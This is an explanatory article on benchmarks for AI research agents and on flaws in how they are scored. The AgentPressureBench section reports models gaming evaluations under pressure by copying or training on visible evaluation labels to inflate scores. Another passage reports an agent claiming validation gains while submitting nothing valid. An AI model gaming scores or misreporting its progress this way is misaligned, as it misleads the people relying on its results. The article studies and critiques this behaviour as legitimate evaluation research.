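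Trying fewer things also limits the problem. Pro² Agent keeps a written list of reasons a model might be performing poorly and uses each experiment to test one of them. On difficult tasks, it reached a medal-level score within five rounds of experiments, while another agent typically tried more than 70 versions of its code.

### Tasks closer to research

Several newer benchmarks use problems from current research instead of old contests. In PostTrainBench, an agent has to improve a language model by training it further. Pro² Agent, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write code and Gemini 3.1 Pro to supervise, did about as well as Claude Code running on Opus 4.7. These scores therefore reflect both the model and the software around it, as on ARC-AGI-3.

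AIRS-Bench compares agents with the best published results on 20 research tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that AIRA2 beat the published result on six of them.

NatureBench's *Scientific ML Agent Benchmark* does the same with 90 tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals. Each agent works for up to four hours in an isolated environment without web search. In a 2026 comparison of ten agents, the best match rate was 47.8%, and the best rate of clearly beating the published result was 17.8%. NatureBench measures the difference as

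g = ± (m − m_paper) / |m_paper|,

where m is the agent's result, m_paper is the published one, and the sign is positive if higher values are better. An agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and clearly beats it if g is above 0.1.

This definition depends heavily on how the paper reported its result. If a paper reported 95% accuracy, even a perfect agent would have a g of only 0.053, so it could never clearly beat the paper. If the paper had instead reported its 5% error rate, an agent with a 4% error rate would have a g of 0.2. The 17.8% figure may therefore understate how often agents made a worthwhile improvement, and the match rate is easier to interpret.

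Published papers also give agents an answer to aim for. Blocking web search stops an agent from looking up the method, but the paper may be in the model's training data. Even if it isn't, the original researchers had already found a question that machine learning could answer, collected the data and chosen a metric.

Agents did much worse on *NanoGPT-Bench*, which reports that Codex, Claude Code and a system called Autoresearch recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made on the same problems. The agents used most of their compute to adjust settings and seldom tried new algorithms. Claude Code and Autoresearch more often considered algorithmic changes but tended not to carry them out. A final score alone might not reveal this, since careful tuning is sometimes enough to match a published result.

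Other organisations have made the tasks longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each, such as training a weather forecasting model and decoding speech from recordings of brain activity. Models attempt each task five times, which gives some indication of how much luck affects the result. Bespoke Labs allows agents unlimited submissions for 24 hours and shows them a validation score each time, but never the hidden test score, partly to test whether so much feedback leads to overfitting.

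Benchmarks now need longer tasks because models finish the shorter ones. In November 2026, METR reported that models usually did at least as well on coding and optimisation as the skilled people it had tested. On newer tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeeded about half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR also found that models had improved on tasks that are hard to score, but warned that research ability is getting harder to measure. Checking whether a program runs faster can take seconds, but an expert may need days to decide whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

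### Agents under pressure to raise a score

People who use coding agents often watch a single score and ask the agent to raise it. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, tested what agents do in that situation. Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine learning tasks based mostly on Kaggle contests. Each task has training data, a public evaluation set whose labels the agent can read, and a private set it can't see. After every round, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

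An agent can get a perfect public score by copying the labels. In a small first experiment on income data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels in all five of their runs. Public accuracy reached 100% every time, while private accuracy stayed near 81%.

In the full benchmark, 13 models made 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues counted 403 runs (30%) as exploitative, though their conclusion gives 462. Exploitation occurred in all 34 tasks. GPT models exploited the labels in 61% of their runs, mostly by copying them, and Claude models did so in 27%, mostly by training on them. On a task to find characters in old Japanese books, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the labels into predictions and got a perfect public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00.

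GPT-5.4 judged whether each run was exploitative. It agreed with human reviewers on 92% of a sample, and most of its mistakes were missed exploits, so the true rate of exploitation may be higher. But training on the public labels is not always cheating. Kaggle contestants often retrain their final model on all the labelled data once they have finished testing. Training on the public labels becomes misleading if the user still treats the public score as a test result.

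Better models exploited the labels more often. The rank correlation between a model's private performance and its exploitation rate peaked at 0.77 after five rounds and was 0.72 after all 30. This comes from only 13 models, and some of the private sets are tiny, with 45 people for the Titanic passenger task and 14 images for a task on cleaning up scanned documents. The ranking of the models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the GPT models and the three Llama models, which almost never exploited the labels, is too large to be noise.

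Chen and colleagues also varied the prompt for four of the models on three tasks. With the usual angry demands, all 12 runs exploited the labels. When the prompt added that the labels were for evaluation and not for training or tuning, 9 of the 12 still exploited them. In one of these, Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels and then copied them into its predictions. When the prompt forbade using the labels for training, tuning or prediction, only one run exploited them.

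The explicit warning clearly worked, but one run in 12 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 38%. Keeping the labels out of the workspace would be safer but less realistic, since engineers normally have their validation labels. An agent that can't see any labels also never has to show that it would use them properly.

The tone of the demands also mattered. When the user was polite, a quarter of the runs had exploited the labels by the fifth round, compared with three-quarters under the usual pressure. The rate fell to 42% when the messages were openly abusive, but with 12 runs for each tone, that drop could easily be chance.

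### How NumeraiAgentBench scores an agent

NumeraiAgentBench enters agents in a live tournament. Each agent has to download about five million rows of Numerai's data, train a model and submit predictions for new rounds. The benchmark has four levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the prompt contains step-by-step instructions and pieces of code. The second level provides general requirements and links to documentation, and the third provides only an objective and the access keys. The fourth uses the same prompt as the third, but the agent runs continuously so it can improve its model from round to round. The agents take turns on one workstation with a single consumer graphics card.

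NumeraiAgentBench gives each run a process score, P, as soon as the run ends. Speed makes up 30% of the score, code quality 25%, research 25%, and resilience 20%.

The speed score is 1 if the agent makes a valid submission within 30 minutes and falls to 0 at 24 hours. Resilience is the share of submissions that succeed. The code quality score depends on an automatic style checker and the number of branches in the code. The research score measures how many of Numerai's resources and how many different websites the agent visited.

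The outcome score arrives after about 20 days:

O = 0.75 × payout + 0.25 × consistency.

Payout combines the accuracy of the predictions with what they add to Numerai's combined forecast, and consistency is the share of rounds in which the agent made a valid submission. The final score is

S = 0.4 × P + 0.6 × O.

The live outcome therefore makes up 60% of the final score, but a quarter of that is for participation, so the predictions themselves count for 45% (0.6 × 0.75). An agent with the worst possible payout score could still get 0.55 by submitting quickly and regularly, writing tidy code and visiting many websites.

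Process points can make up for worse predictions. In a hypothetical case, Agent A quickly submits a simple model, while Agent B spends a whole day on a much better one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0 | 0 |
| Resilience | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Code quality | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Research | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Process score | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Payout | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Consistency | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outcome score | 0.625 | 0.85 |
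| Final score | 0.775 | 0.730 |

Agent A wins even though B's payout score is 0.30 higher. Speed alone can offset a payout difference of 0.27. This scoring makes the benchmark less realistic, because a fund would gladly wait a day for better predictions and wouldn't care how many websites the agent had visited. The research score is also easy to game, since an agent can open pages without using them.

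Actual process scores have varied less than in this example. NumeraiAgentBench's *Claude Code* page lists 22 sessions from February and March 2026. The 19 that produced a submission all scored between 0.86 and 1.00, a difference that changes the final score by at most 0.056. A session that timed out after 24 hours scored 0.890, the same as one that lasted three minutes. The three sessions without a submission scored between 0.25 and 0.36. So far, the process score has mainly distinguished sessions that produced a submission from those that did not.

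### An ensemble of 2,400 models

The agent at the fourth level, a version of Claude Code, built an ensemble that combined the predictions of many models. It trained new models around the clock and kept those that raised the ensemble's correlation with the target on the validation data. According to the NumeraiAgentBench activity feed, the ensemble grew from 1,757 models in the 20 March 2026 recap to 2,449 in the 8 May recap, and its validation correlation rose from 0.072 to 0.100.

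This resembles Blum and Hardt's attack on a leaderboard, which combines many slightly lucky answer sheets. But combining many weak models is also a standard and legitimate method. If each model has a correlation of ρ with the target and the models have an average correlation of r with each other, a large, equally weighted ensemble reaches about

ρ / √r.

According to one recap, a single model typically had a correlation of 0.023. An ensemble of such models could reach 0.10 without selection only if their average correlation with each other were as low as about 0.05. Models trained on the same stocks are usually much more correlated than that. Another agent in the benchmark reported correlations of around 0.5 between its neural networks, and at that level the ensemble would reach 0.033. This is only a rough check, because the agent also tuned the weights of its models and some models did better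 than 0.023.

The agent's experiments with random seeds suggest more directly that some of the improvement was luck. The agent had found that certain seeds produced unusually many useful models for one target. It then trained hundreds of models with the same seeds for five other targets, and none improved the ensemble. A seed contains no information about stocks, so its success on a single target is probably an accident of the validation data.

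Live scores would show how much of the 0.10 was real, but the activity feed includes only validation results. In March, NumeraiAgentBench's *Claude Code (Level 4 - Autonomous Loop)* page listed the agent's final score as pending. The closest thing to a live result is a mention of "persistently negative BMC scores" in the third-level agent's notes. BMC measures what a model adds to Numerai's own Benchmark Models, so these scores are a poor sign for that agent, but they aren't evidence about the larger ensemble. The validation score is very likely too high, by an unknown amount.

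The recaps are also unreliable about dates. The one for 14 April describes a submission to a round that opened on 8 May. It lists about 2,450 models in the ensemble, while the recap for 22 April lists about 1,900. The recap for 24 April describes the third-level agent using an ensemble of three models with a validation correlation of 0.035, but a recap from four days later lists its submission to that same round as seven models with a correlation of 0.086. Whoever or whatever wrote the recaps probably used the agents' latest notes to describe earlier rounds. The ensemble probably did grow, but the timing is uncertain.

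All the agents in the NumeraiAgentBench feed are versions of Claude Code with different prompts, and most rounds had one or two of them. The benchmark therefore can't yet compare models from different companies, and even its comparison of prompts uses very few agents.

### Is stock prediction too narrow?

The strongest evidence that live tournaments are realistic is the problems agents had in them. The third-level agent found that models trained on old data predicted worse than chance on recent data, so it retrained on newer data. The fourth-level agent once recorded a correlation of zero for about ten experiments in a row before it noticed that training had been crashing silently. Later, the program for submitting its predictions marked failed submissions as done. When two parts of its system required different numbers of features, it fell back on a simpler ensemble of 158 models. The third-level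 agent made no valid submission in ten consecutive rounds from 27 April to 8 May, although it reported steady improvements on validation data in its notes.

An engineer who runs a prediction system would recognise all of these problems. Most of them would never come up in MLE-bench, because an agent submits one file and stops. Its medal doesn't depend on whether the model would still work a month later.

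The objection is that the work in Numerai is narrow. Numerai supplies a finished table of numbers and chooses the target, so entrants do little of the collecting and cleaning that takes up much of an engineer's time. The agents mostly trained decision trees and small neural networks on one graphics card, and didn't work with images or text or train a large language model. MLE-bench covers 15 categories of problem, and PostTrainBench is much closer to what researchers at an AI company do.

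Both points are sound because they concern different parts of the job. A good record in a live tournament would be evidence that an agent can validate its models honestly and keep them running, which few static benchmarks test, but it would be weak evidence that the agent could improve a language model. MLE-bench covers a variety of tasks but provides little evidence of how an agent copes when the data change.

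The narrowness comes more from the choice of stocks than from the live format. An organiser could score the weather models in FrontierSWE on next week's weather and have results in days. But a large part of machine learning research can't be scored by waiting for an outcome. If an agent proposes a new way to train language models, somebody has to design a test to find out whether it works better.
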